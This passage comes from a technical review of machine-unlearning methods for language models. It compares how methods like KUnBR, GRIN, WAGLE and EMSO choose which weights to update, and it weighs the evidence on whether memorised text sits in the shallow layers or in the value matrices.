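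Whether changing a weight alters its rounded value depends on where the weight starts as well as on the size of the change. The methods treat a change of half a rounding step as enough, but it isn't always. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a change from 0.26 to 0.32 is more than half a step, but both numbers round to 0.3. A smaller change, from 0.34 to 0.36, takes the rounded value from 0.3 to 0.4.

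By their measure, 5.6% of the weights that FOM-UL updated changed by at least half a 4-bit step, compared with 0.7% for gradient ascent on the whole model. They also report a median change of 1.18 half-steps for FOM-UL, which is difficult to reconcile with the 5.6% because it would mean that most weights changed by more than half a step.

The results are less favourable to FOM-UL after quantisation than at full precision. The closest competitor here is NPO combined with SURE, an earlier method designed to survive quantisation.

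| Precision | Overlap: FOM-UL | Overlap: SURE with NPO | Retain-set: FOM-UL | Retain-set: SURE with NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.24 | 1.60 | 2.90 | 1.96 |
| 8-bit | 2.04 | 2.06 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 4-bit | 2.44 | 2.42 | 2.04 | 1.80 |

At 4 bits, FOM-UL's overlap is almost twice its full-precision value, and it no longer leads in forgetting. It still does better than NPO on all layers, which has an overlap of 3.68. Its advantage on the retain set also shrinks greatly.

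### Ranking groups of layers

KUnBR, the method in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, ranks groups of neighbouring layers by what its developers call knowledge density. For layer ℓ this is

K_ℓ = E ‖∇_ℓ L‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute values of the layer's gradients, and E is the average over the forget set. KUnBR divides each K_ℓ by the total for all layers, then adds up the shares within each group. The ranking omits the correction for the retain set, which is step 2 of the common procedure.

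The developers justify the name by citing earlier evidence that MLPs store knowledge, and they infer that a larger gradient means more knowledge to remove. Their own measurements cast doubt on this inference. The density rose sharply in the last two layers, and they suspected that this reflected those layers' role in producing the output rather than a concentration of knowledge, so they excluded the group containing them. When they tried updating only groups near the output, accuracy on the forget set barely fell. If a layer's role in producing the output can inflate the density there, other layers' roles could distort it elsewhere.

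In KUnBR's default settings, the ranking has little influence on which blocks are chosen. The researchers divided the 32 layers of each model they tested, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, into eight groups of four. One group is excluded and KUnBR selects six of the remaining seven, so the ranking decides only which one to leave out. On Years, a set of multiple-choice questions about the dates of 20th-century events, selecting two groups worked about as well as selecting six. Accuracy on the forget set was 23.4% with two groups and 24.1% with six, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

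KUnBR's more distinctive feature is how it trains the selected groups:

1. It first applies gradient difference to the whole model for a short time.
2. It takes one selected group from this partly unlearned model and inserts it into a copy of the original.
3. It freezes the rest of the copy and trains the inserted group with gradient difference.
4. It puts the trained group back into the partly unlearned model, and repeats the process for the next group.

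This is meant to get around what the developers call cover layers. If ordinary unlearning changes a late layer so that it blocks an answer, that largely satisfies the objective, and earlier layers can keep the information that produced the answer. In the copy, the late layer still has its original weights, so the inserted group has to stop the answer by itself. Each insertion resembles a test of whether one group of layers is sufficient to do this. But the researchers don't report how well each copy forgets, so their results don't show which groups would pass.

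The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the forget set. Random Birthdays consists of invented people and their years of birth, and MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Dataset | Original model | Gradient difference | KUnBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Birthdays | 99.3% | 64.9% | 36.9% |
| WMDP | 65.6% | 30.5% | 29.2% |
| Years | 63.2% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
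| MMLU | 54.7% | 35.0% | 16.5% |

KUnBR removed much more knowledge than gradient difference on two datasets and about as much on the others, but its main advantage appeared when the researchers retrained the models on part of the forgotten material. The MMLU score of 16.5% is odd because a model that had simply lost the knowledge should score about 25% by guessing. The lower score suggests that the model avoids correct answers, which would require it to retain some trace of them.

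KUnBR preserved general abilities about as well as gradient difference did. After unlearning WMDP, both methods scored 40.2 on a reasoning test, and KUnBR scored slightly higher on factual questions (52.3 compared with 50.2). None of the four forget sets tests whether a model can recite a passage.

### Ranking single weights by a ratio

GRIN, the method of Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, applies the forget-to-retain ratio to every weight separately:

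score_i = |f_i| / (|r_i| + ε)

Here f_i and r_i are the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to weight i. The ratio can be high just because r_i is close to zero. For example, a weight with f_i = 0.001 and r_i = 0.00001 has a ratio of 100, while one with f_i = 0.5 and r_i = 0.1 has a ratio of 5, even though changing the second weight affects the forget set far more.

To limit this problem, Anjarlekar and Pombra set ε to the 5th percentile of the retain gradients. Adding ε reduces the score by at most half for the 95% of weights whose retain gradients exceed this value, so it has a strong effect only on the few weights with the smallest retain gradients.

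GRIN then adds random noise to the selected weights before training them. The model has already learned the forget set, so its loss there is low and its gradients tend to be small, which can make unlearning slow to start. The noise is meant to move the weights out of this state. It also damages the model directly, so any extra forgetting could come from the damage as well as from better training.

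GRIN selects a large share of the weights. Anjarlekar and Pombra tried 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and kept the best for each task. Even 20% is about 1.4 billion weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, so GRIN is closer to full training with some weights protected than to an edit of a small memory store.

The TOFU experiment used a version of Llama-2 7B that had been trained on the invented authors, and aimed to make it forget 10% of them. The scores below measure how much of the reference answers the model reproduces. Before unlearning, the model scores 0.98 on both the authors to be forgotten and the rest.

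| Objective | All weights: forget | All weights: retain | GRIN: forget | GRIN: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PO | 0.084 | 0.908 | 0.076 | 0.956 |
| Gradient difference | 0.520 | 0.736 | 0.722 | 0.842 |
| NPO | 0.017 | 0.465 | 0.390 | 0.550 |

GRIN improved both scores only with PO. With the other objectives it preserved more but also forgot less, as one would expect from any gentler update. Noise made little difference in the PO runs, where the ratio alone gave scores of 0.079 and 0.956.

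The PO result also overstates the forgetting. Anjarlekar and Pombra measured how much probability the model gave to keywords in the true answers. On the forget set, this score was 0.971 for the original model and 0.948 after GRIN. The model had learned to refuse, but it still gave a high probability to the names and titles missing from its answers.

On the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, GRIN with NPO reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 45% to 26%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.7%. Training all the weights gave 28.2% on the WMDP questions and 57.1% on MMLU. With gradient difference, GRIN and full training had identical scores on both tests.

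### WAGLE's two-level score

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, took a more theoretical approach to scoring individual weights. They asked how the forget loss would respond if one rescaled a weight and then readjusted the model to perform as well as possible on the retain set. This is a two-level optimisation problem, since the outer question about forgetting depends on the solution to an inner problem about retention:

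L_forget(e ⊙ θ*(e)),  where θ*(e) = argmin_θ L_retain(e ⊙ θ)

The vector e contains a multiplier for each weight, all equal to 1 in the original model. The derivation has three main steps. It approximates the effect of changing a multiplier by the slope at e = 1. It then uses the chain rule to add the direct effect of rescaling the weight to the indirect effect of readjusting the model. The indirect effect depends on the curvature of the retain loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. Computing this for billions of weights is impractical, so Jia and colleagues replace it with a single constant γ. The resulting score is

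S_i = θ_i f_i − (1/γ) r_i f_i

The first term estimates how rescaling weight i changes the forget loss, and the second adjusts for the retain set. WAGLE selects the weights with the largest absolute values of S_i.

If the retain loss has a single best solution, solving the two-level problem exactly gives every weight a score of zero. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its multiplier rises to 1.1. The inner step readjusts the weight to 0.5/1.1, which brings the product back to 0.5 and leaves the forget loss unchanged. The scores that WAGLE uses come from the approximation, which leaves out part of this readjustment. They may still be useful, but the derivation doesn't establish that they measure a weight's influence, so the case for them rests on the experiments.

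The value of γ also affects which weights the formula selects. WAGLE sets it to 0.000001 for TOFU and WMDP, so the second term is larger whenever the retain gradient exceeds a millionth of the weight. In practice, S_i then depends mainly on the product of the two gradients, and WAGLE favours weights that matter for both sets. This is nearly the opposite of GRIN, which divides by the retain gradient. Ranking the four blocks in the worked example by this product would put A first, with 120, and C last, with 0.5.

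For a task based on the Harry Potter books, γ was 10,000. This makes the second term negligible, so the score is close to |θ_i f_i|, with almost no correction for the retain set.

Like GRIN, WAGLE changes most of the model. It worked best when it selected 80–95% of the weights, so it may help mainly by keeping the other 5–20% unchanged. The next table compares WAGLE with training all the weights. Forgetting is an average of several measures on a scale from 0 to 1. For TOFU, utility is the average accuracy and answer quality on other questions. For WMDP, it is MMLU accuracy.

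| Benchmark and objective | All weights: forgetting | All weights: utility | WAGLE: forgetting | WAGLE: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, gradient difference | 0.516 | 0.812 | 0.535 | 0.813 |
| TOFU, NPO | 0.958 | 0.562 | 0.960 | 0.619 |
| TOFU, PO | 0.723 | 0.889 | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| WMDP, gradient difference | 0.656 | 0.446 | 0.687 | 0.553 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.687 | 0.375 | 0.703 | 0.503 |

WAGLE did better in every row, but most of its gains on TOFU were small. Its gains on WMDP were larger, with MMLU accuracy about 11 to 13 percentage points higher. Anjarlekar and Pombra did not see this advantage when they ran WAGLE with NPO on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. MMLU accuracy was 57.1% after training all the weights and 56.2% after using WAGLE. The two tests used different forget sets and settings, but the results suggest that much of the original gain came from comparing WAGLE with a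 run that had badly damaged the model.

The Harry Potter task comes closest to testing memorised text. WAGLE reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the books to 0.043, compared with 0.074 from training all the weights. However, the overlap was only 0.165 before unlearning, so the model had not been reciting much of the books.

### Choosing without a retain set

A developer may not have a retain set that represents everything the model should still be able to do. *Get Confused Cautiously* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, 2024) therefore proposes EMSO, a method that uses only the forget set. EMSO makes the model less certain about the next token by increasing the entropy of its predictions, which means spreading probability more evenly over the vocabulary, rather than by making the memorised words unlikely.

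EMSO ranks the same kinds of block as the GPT-Neo study did, namely one head's slice of an attention matrix or a whole MLP matrix. The score of a block with D weights is

M = cos(∇L_recall, ∇L_entropy) · ‖∇L_entropy‖₁ / √D

L_recall is the ordinary loss on the passage, and L_entropy is a loss that falls as entropy rises. The cosine is 1 if their gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Training moves the weights against the gradient of L_entropy, which also lowers L_recall and strengthens the memory if the cosine is positive, but weakens the memory if it is negative. EMSO updates the two blocks with the most negative scores and can select again later.

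Zhang and colleagues divide by √D to remove the effect of block size, but the sum of absolute gradients grows in proportion to D, so the score still grows with √D. In GPT-Neo 125M, an MLP matrix has 48 times as many weights as a head's slice of W_V. With the same average absolute gradient and the same cosine, its score would be about seven times as large.

The forget set consisted of 15,000 sequences of 200 tokens from GPT-Neo's pretraining data, chosen because the models could reproduce them from memory. In the results below, recall is the share of tokens that the model ranks first when given the true text up to that point. Perplexity is measured on other text, and MAUVE measures how closely the model's output resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score.

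| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | MAUVE before | MAUVE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 78.9% | 61.5% | 27.69 | 27.33 | 0.702 | 0.610 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 95.3% | 62.3% | 16.99 | 21.92 | 0.762 | 0.694 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 96.6% | 70.1% | 13.83 | 19.06 | 0.790 | 0.713 |

The largest model still predicted 70% of the tokens correctly, although an unknown share of those were ordinary guesses. A 30% error rate would break most exact recitations, but it does not show that the passages are gone.

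Further runs on the smallest model tested the objective, the block selection and the direction term separately. Training two selected blocks with gradient ascent instead of the entropy objective destroyed the model's ability to write, reducing MAUVE to 0.006. With the entropy objective, training EMSO's two blocks gave a recall of 57.3% and a MAUVE score of 0.602, compared with 59.8% and 0.387 for training the whole model. Selecting blocks by gradient size alone gave 59.0% and 0.529, so taking direction into account improved both scores.

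### Other selection rules

Several methods developed for image models follow the same pattern. SLUG, by Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), computes the gradients once and selects a single layer where the forget gradient is large compared with the weights and points in a different direction from the retain gradient. DEL, by Torkzadehmahani and colleagues (2024), resets the selected weights and then retrains them. RAZOR, by Ranjan and colleagues, adapts the forget-to-retain ratio to image models.

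| Method | Unit ranked | Basis of the score | Share updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOM-UL | Layer | Forget gradient divided by retain gradient | Parts of the selected layers, reported as 0.1% of Llama-2 7B |
| KUnBR | Group of four layers | Size of the forget gradient | Six of eight groups |
| GRIN | Single weight | Forget gradient divided by retain gradient | 20–80% of weights |
| WAGLE | Single weight | Weight and both gradients, balanced by γ | 80–95% of weights |
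| EMSO | One head's slice of a matrix, or an MLP matrix | Size and direction of the entropy gradient | Two blocks at a time |
| SLUG | Layer | Relative size and direction of the forget gradient | One layer |

The methods also differ on depth. FOM-UL's highest-scoring layers were mostly in the middle and later parts of the model, while most of the blocks EMSO selected were near the input.

### Selecting directions instead of blocks

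All of these methods assume that one can isolate a memory by picking out certain weights. But a matrix can also hold information in a pattern that runs through all of its entries. Take the matrix

W = [5 4; 4 5] = 4.5 · [1 1; 1 1] + 0.5 · [1 −1; −1 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Suppose ordinary text produces inputs like (1, 1), while one memorised passage produces (1, −1). The first pattern handles the ordinary input and gives zero for the other, and the second pattern does the reverse. Removing the second pattern leaves 4.5 in every position. The output for (1, 1) is still (9, 9), but the output for (1, −1) changes from (1, −1) to (0, 0). The edit removes the response to the passage by changing all four weights slightly, and no individual weight contained it.

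Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, look for such patterns, or directions, by means of curvature. A direction has high curvature if moving the weights along it makes the loss rise steeply. For a matrix with inputs a, and with g as the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, the curvature of a pattern that reads from input direction v and writes to output direction u is approximately

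curvature(u, v) ≈ E[(v · a)²] · E[(u · g)²]

The averages cover a broad sample of text, so a direction that many texts use has high average curvature. A memorised passage may depend strongly on a direction that other texts hardly use, and that direction is almost flat on average. The edit keeps the high-curvature directions and removes the flatter ones.

This approach needs no forget set, because it distinguishes directions by how widely the model uses them. In the experiments, it suppressed the recitation of memorised text better than an earlier method that selects individual weights, and it did less damage to general predictions. The model mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a supplied text, but it got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a supplied text. This suggests that arithmetic and factual recall also depend on specialised directions.

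The lack of a forget set is a serious limitation for a developer who has to remove one particular book. The edit affects rarely used directions in general, so it cannot remove that book without affecting the model's other memorised text.

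## Is memorisation concentrated in the shallow layers?

Unlearning methods select blocks at very different depths, and researchers who have studied depth directly also disagree. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025), Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal bypassed the attention in one layer at a time and concluded that the deeper layers are responsible for memorisation. In September 2026, Eichin and colleagues reported that Pythia models learn memorised text mainly in their lower layers, and that removing about 16,000 well-chosen weights from a billion-parameter model stops it reciting that text.

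The two groups changed different parts of the models and measured damage differently, so both sets of results could be right. The results support the narrower claim that many memorised passages in small models depend on a mechanism near the input, but they don't show that the models store the passages there.

### Splitting up the effect of a training step

Eichin and colleagues began with the historical question of where training wrote the memory. Suppose that a training step subtracts a vector u from the model's weights. Its influence on the loss for a passage is

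influence = −Φ · u = −‖Φ‖ ‖u‖ cos(Φ, u)

Here Φ is the gradient of the loss on the passage, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. This averaging makes the split exact. A negative influence means the step lowered the loss, so the model got better at predicting the passage.

The first factor, ‖Φ‖, is the sensitivity, or how strongly the loss changes when the weights change. The second, ‖u‖, is the size of the update. The cosine is the alignment, which is positive when the update points in a direction that lowers the loss on the passage. If Φ is (3, 4), for example, the small update (0.1, 0) lowers the loss by 0.3. The update (0.4, −0.3) is five times as long but has no effect, because it is at right angles to Φ.

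Self-alignment is the alignment between a passage's gradient and the update from training on that passage. With plain gradient descent and a small step, it would be close to 1. Pythia's developers used a version of Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so the update points in a different direction from the passage's gradient. For most of Pythia-1B's training, self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for sequences the model did not memorise.

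For each of six models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers chose 32 recited sequences, 32 recollected ones and 64 controls that the model could not recite. They filtered out code and repeated phrases. To simulate an update at each of 33 checkpoints, they inserted the sequences into a batch of ordinary training text.

Most of these exposures never happened in the real training run, since a recollected sequence occurs at most five times in the data. The scores therefore show where a model would learn a passage if it were trained on it at that point in training, which may differ from where the model actually learned it.

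### What peaks in the lower layers

Throughout training, the loss on memorised sequences was most sensitive to changes in the lower layers of the 16-layer Pythia-1B. Self-alignment was also highest there, but updates were largest in the input embeddings and similar in size everywhere else.

The peaks in sensitivity and self-alignment are not independent findings. For a group of weights r, such as one layer, Eichin and colleagues define its contribution to the alignment as

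contribution_r = (Φ_r · u_r) / (‖Φ‖ ‖u‖)

The denominator uses the lengths of the whole model's gradient and update, so a layer that accounts for much of the gradient will tend to contribute much of the alignment, even if the angle between its gradient and update is no better than in other layers. Part of the second peak therefore reflects the same large gradients that produced the first.

When the researchers grouped the weights by type instead of depth, the MLPs contributed the most self-alignment for recited sequences. For recollected sequences, the input embeddings contributed about as much as the MLPs. Size could explain some of the MLPs' lead, because they have about twice as many weights as the attention matrices in each Pythia layer. But size isn't the whole explanation, because the MLPs' self-alignment was only about half as high for the controls, even though the matrices were the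 same size. The query, key and value matrices also aligned much more strongly for memorised text than for the controls.

The model also tended to lose recited text in its lower layers. Updates from other training data raised the loss on recited sequences, mainly through layers 0 to 3. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, had a similar effect. Both affected recollected sequences much less. Eichin and colleagues suggest that a model needs many copies of some passages because each copy repairs damage done by the rest of the data. The effect was weaker in larger models.

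### Stopping recall by removing weights

Influence scores describe learning, so Eichin and colleagues also tested whether the final model needed the most influential weights to reproduce the memorised text. They summed each weight's influence over the 64 memorised sequences, ranked the weights by how much they had lowered the loss, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero in the final model.

Input embeddings dominated the first ranking, and zeroing them damaged ordinary predictions along with recall. The researchers concluded that the large embedding scores were a side effect of training and left the embeddings out of the later rankings.

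The method worked much better without the embeddings. In Pythia-1B, zeroing 0.0002 of the eligible weights almost eliminated recitation, even when the ranking was based on only the first 2,000 of about 143,000 training steps. With rankings from later in training, 0.00002 was enough. The paper's appendix defines these thresholds as fractions, although the paper refers to a "top-K%" set in one place. The smaller threshold is therefore 0.002%, or about 16,000 of the roughly 800 million weights outside the embeddings, compared with about 524,000 weights in a single head's slice of W_V in this model.

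The smaller ablations raised the loss on the control sequences by less than 0.1, increasing perplexity by less than about 11%. The researchers found similarly effective small sets in the other models they tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Most of the weights they removed were in attention, although the MLPs had contributed the most self-alignment. Both can be true because the MLPs' contribution is a total over many weights, while the removed weights were those with the most extreme individual values. Suppose that 10,000 MLP weights each lower the loss by 0.001, and 100 attention weights each lower it by 0.03. The MLP weights contribute 10 in total and the attention weights only 3, but a list of the top 100 weights would contain only attention weights.

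It is unclear whether the 16,000 weights store the 64 sequences or belong to a mechanism that the model uses to recite many texts, because the researchers ranked the weights and tested the ablation on the same sequences. A useful further test would be to zero the same weights and check whether the model can still recite memorised sequences not used in the ranking. If it couldn't, the weights would probably belong to a shared mechanism.

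Other results from the study favour a shared mechanism. Training on one recited sequence tended to help with other recited sequences, and until about step 20,000 this effect came largely from attention in the lower layers. So the researchers took the three attention layers where this alignment was strongest and disabled each head in turn. Most heads made little difference, but disabling head 0 of layer 0 left only 6 of the 64 memorised sequences extractable, 5 of them recited and 1 recollected.

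This did more general damage than removing the 16,000 weights. The control loss rose by about 0.25, or a 28% increase in perplexity. The search also covered only three layers, so it could not show whether a head in another layer would have had the same effect.

Eichin and colleagues found a head like this only in models with up to 1 billion parameters. In models with 1.4 billion or more, the same search failed, and the strongest attention alignment between sequences moved to higher layers. They suggest that larger models have a more refined mechanism with several copies. If so, the shallow location of the head may be a feature of small models.

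### Bypassing attention one layer at a time

Menta and colleagues tested larger models, namely GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and Pythia with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. In one layer at a time, they replaced the attention shares A_ij with the identity matrix, so that each token attended only to itself. A head's output then becomes

output_i = W_O W_V x_i

The layer can no longer move information between tokens, but W_V, W_O and the MLP still operate. The researchers chose this approach because setting the attention output to zero tended to make the models produce gibberish. The experiment therefore tests whether recall needs the layer to move information between tokens. It is weak evidence about the value matrix, because that matrix still transforms each token's own vector.

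For each model family, the researchers used 15,000 passages that models of every size had memorised. The GPT-Neo models received 150 tokens and had to produce the next 50, while the Pythia models received 32 and had to produce the next 32. The researchers measured general ability with tests of science knowledge, common sense and last-word prediction, and with perplexity on Wikipedia.

In the 24-layer GPT-Neo 1.3B, bypassing attention in one layer in the last quarter greatly reduced recitation and had little effect on the other tests. Bypassing attention in an early layer also eliminated almost all recitation, but benchmark accuracy fell to chance. The first layer was a partial exception, because some benchmark scores stayed high when it was bypassed, even though the model could no longer write coherent text.

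A model that has lost most of its language ability will fail to recite a passage wherever the memory was stored, so the early-layer results do not show that memorisation is located elsewhere. Menta and colleagues have good evidence that intervening in the later layers disrupts recitation more selectively, but this does not establish their conclusion that those layers are primarily responsible for memorisation.

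In experiments on groups of layers, bypassing all the attention in any quarter of a model reduced exact recitation to nearly zero in all six models. Exact recall therefore depended on attention at every depth. The last quarter stood out only because bypassing it did the least damage to other abilities.

Even the drop in the last quarter may not be specific to memorised text. Reciting 50 tokens exactly requires 50 correct predictions. If a bypass left the model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, and the errors were independent, it would recite only about 8% of the passages. A multiple-choice score might hardly change, because the model only has to rank the correct answer above a few alternatives. Perplexity on Wikipedia also changed little, so the late bypasses did not simply break the models. But showing that memorised text is especially vulnerable would also require measuring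 how often the same bypass changes the model's continuations of ordinary text. Stoehr and colleagues found that even updating random weights in the smaller GPT-Neo changed many of those continuations.

Menta and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the difference between early and late layers. A bypass changes a layer's output, and the following layers can amplify that change. They derive an upper bound on the change after one further layer, and this bound can be larger when the bypass comes earlier. This might explain the collapse after early bypasses. However, the actual change may be well below the bound, and the derivation applies equally to memorised text and other text. They also assume that only the last token's vector changes, whereas a real bypass also alters the vectors of earlier tokens.

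### Updating and steering at different depths

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, compared several groups of layers to find which ones a developer should update, since necessity tests don't show this. Their method changes only the last MLP matrix in each selected layer, training the model to shift its internal representations of the forget set away from their original directions.

To choose the layers, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Using 1,000 factual statements, they added noise to the input tokens' vectors, restored one component's original output and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. The MLPs in layers 3 to 6 had the largest effects, so a simple ranking by effect would have selected them.

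Updating layers 3 to 6 led to poor forgetting and severely damaged general ability. Updating deeper layers, 12 to 15 or 21 to 24, also failed to produce effective forgetting. Layers 6 to 9 worked best, and selections from layers 4 to 9 worked consistently well.

All the models in the study have 32 or 36 layers, so layers 6 to 9 are still in the first third. The results are evidence against updating the very first layers, but not against updating shallow layers more broadly. They also show that restoring a component can bring back an answer even when updating that component is a poor way to remove the answer.

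Fang and colleagues suggest that the first few layers process general features that all kinds of text need. KUDA's design may also contribute to the result. It applies its forgetting objective to the representation at the last selected layer, so changing the selected layers from 3–6 to 6–9 also moves the objective from layer 6 to layer 9. To protect other knowledge, it uses a fixed cutoff to find directions that the retain set uses little, and limits updates to those directions. Activations can differ in scale between layers, so the same cutoff may give more protection at one depth than another. A fair comparison of depths would require tuning the settings separately for each group of layers.

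Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, studied depth without changing any weights. Their method, GUARD-IT, finds a direction associated with the forget set and subtracts it from the residual stream at one layer. It then rescales the result to its original length:

h′ = (h − αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

Here h is the original vector, v is the direction to subtract and α is the strength. A gate compares each question with the forget set and applies the change only if the question is related.

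The researchers tried different layers and strengths in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, to make the model forget 1% of the invented authors in TOFU. They report the harmonic mean of forgetting and general utility. Utility stayed at 0.60 throughout, so the forgetting scores can be calculated from the reported means. At a strength of 0.1, forgetting ranged from about 0.46 to 0.76 in layers 1 to 4, but only from 0.07 to 0.29 in layers 9 to 14. The unmodified model scored 0.07, and a model retrained without those authors scored 0.62.

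Steering the early layers also made the answers less fluent. On a scale from 0 to 1, fluency fell below 0.7 at strengths of 0.2 or less when layers 1 and 2 were steered. Steering layers 4 and 7 at a strength of 0.2 gave the best compromise, with fluency of 0.83 and 0.80. At higher strengths, fluency was between 0.60 and 0.70 for every layer from 1 to 12.

A change in layer 2 passes through many more layers than a change in layer 14, and each can amplify it. Early steering could therefore have a stronger effect even if the model stored the facts in later layers. The gate prevents steering from affecting unrelated questions, so the constant utility score doesn't mean that early steering is harmless. When Turani and colleagues removed the gate and used a single direction for the whole forget set, utility fell from 0.60 to zero.

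In an earlier experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that steering had more effect in early layers (*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*). They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as combinations of a few features. In a 26-layer Gemma model, they steered with features linked to hazardous cybersecurity knowledge at layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23. Accuracy on questions about that knowledge fell most at layer 3, and the effect generally shrank with depth. They did not compare the damage to other abilities across layers, so steering at layer 3 may just have disrupted the model most overall.

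### The case for dispersal

Before large language models, research on image classifiers suggested that early layers learn general patterns and later layers memorise exceptions. Menta and colleagues later concluded much the same about attention. In 2023, *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* tested the idea and found that no layer or small group of layers held the memorised examples.

The researchers trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the images had random wrong labels. No general rule predicts a random label, so a network can only learn these labels by memorising them. The mislabelled images contributed about as much to the measured gradients as all the correctly labelled ones combined, but no layer stood out as learning mainly from them.

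Next, the researchers reset one layer of a fully trained network to its weights from earlier in training. For most of the first 30 epochs (passes through the training data), the networks had memorised fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images, but resetting the final layers to their weights from that period had little effect on the finished networks' memory of these images. The layers that did matter varied between network designs and were the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

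In a further experiment, the researchers reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the rest of the network and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network then gave nearly all the mislabelled images their old, wrong labels again, although the reset layer had not been retrained on them. The other layers had kept enough information to reproduce those labels, and the retraining had made it usable again.

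The study traced memorisation to neurons that were few as well as scattered across layers. Disabling around five was often enough to change the network's answer for a mislabelled image, while a correctly labelled image required about three times as many. A memory can therefore depend on very few neurons without being confined to one depth, and Eichin and colleagues' small sets of weights might also be spread across layers in larger language models.

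The study also showed that the training method can determine where a network memorises. The researchers reserved some neurons for individual examples, switching them on only when those examples came up in training. Disabling the reserved neurons after training reduced accuracy on mislabelled images from 99% to 3% on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, with only a small effect on the other training images. This makes it less likely that all networks naturally memorise at the same depth.

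These results are only indirect evidence about text. A classifier has to recall one label per image, while a language model reciting a passage must recall a long series of tokens and use each one to find the next. This may need a shared mechanism for retrieving context, which an image classifier doesn't have.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments on language models. None found that the very first layers are the best place to intervene once damage is considered. The single head in small Pythia models is a possible exception.

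| Study | What the researchers changed | Depth they favoured | Material | How they measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichin and colleagues | Individual weights or single heads | Lower layers | Passages from pretraining, without code or repeated phrases | Loss on unmemorised passages |
| Menta and colleagues | All attention routing in a layer | Last quarter | Passages from pretraining that models of every size had memorised | Benchmarks and perplexity |
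| Fang and colleagues | MLP weights in several layers | Layers 6–9 of 32 or 36 | Knowledge questions | Performance on other knowledge |
| Turani and colleagues | Activations at one layer | Layers 4 and 7 of 16 | Facts about invented authors, learned in fine-tuning | Fluency, and utility with a gate |
| Wang and colleagues | Activations at one layer | Layer 3 of 26 | Hazardous knowledge | Not compared by layer |

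Much of the conflict between the two studies of recitation comes from the different sizes of their interventions. Pythia-1B has eight attention heads per layer, so disabling one leaves seven working, while bypassing a layer stops all eight from moving information. A shallow layer could contain one head that matters especially for recitation and others that the model needs for nearly all text. Disabling only that one head would then look like a selective way to stop recall, while bypassing the whole layer would make the model collapse.

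One could test this by bypassing single heads throughout a model and comparing heads whose bypassing harms performance on ordinary text equally. If bypassing early heads still reduced recitation more than bypassing late ones, that would be much better evidence that memorisation is concentrated in the shallow layers than either study offers.

The choice of text may also have affected the results, but it does not explain the conflict in any simple way. Eichin and colleagues removed code and repetitive sequences, and they studied common and rare passages separately. Menta and colleagues chose passages that even the smaller models had memorised, which probably favours text with many copies or a predictable form. Dentan and colleagues found that attention in Pythia's lower layers mattered mainly for predictable passages. On that basis, Menta's selection should favour the lower layers and Eichin's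 filter should weaken their role, but the two studies found the opposite.

The other three studies are about knowledge rather than recitation. Their results can help a developer decide where to intervene, but they can't show where a model stores the exact wording of a passage.

Model size may also matter. Eichin and colleagues found a single critical head only in models with up to 1 billion parameters, while the smallest model Menta and colleagues tested has 1.3 billion. Both groups found that recall becomes harder to disrupt at a single point as models grow. In the larger Pythia models, bypassing one layer affected recitation less, and Eichin and colleagues found no critical head. The evidence for a shallow bottleneck is therefore weakest in the larger models, which also tend to memorise more text.

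## Do value matrices matter more than the other matrices?

Value matrices seem to learn new text more readily than query and key matrices do. The evidence that they matter more than the MLP matrices is much weaker, because most experiments that include both favour the MLPs. A result in favour of value matrices would not by itself show that the shallow ones matter more than the deep ones, because every layer has a value matrix and most studies that compare types of matrix change all the layers at once.

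### Why W_V is easier to edit than W_Q

The attention formula gives one reason to expect a difference. A head's attention shares, A_ij, depend on W_Q and W_K but not on W_V or W_O, so one can move W_V outside the sum:

output_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = W_O W_V x̄_i,  where x̄_i = Σ_j A_ij x_j

Here x̄_i is the attention-weighted average of the token vectors. Adding a change Δ to W_V changes the output by W_O Δ x̄_i, which is linear in Δ. The effect of changing W_O alone is also linear, but changing both matrices at once adds a term containing the product of the two changes.

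A change Δ to W_Q works differently. It shifts each attention score by an amount δ_ij that is proportional to Δ, but the scores then pass through the softmax, so the new shares are

A′_ij = A_ij exp(δ_ij) / Σ_k A_ik exp(δ_ik),  where δ_ij = (Δ x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

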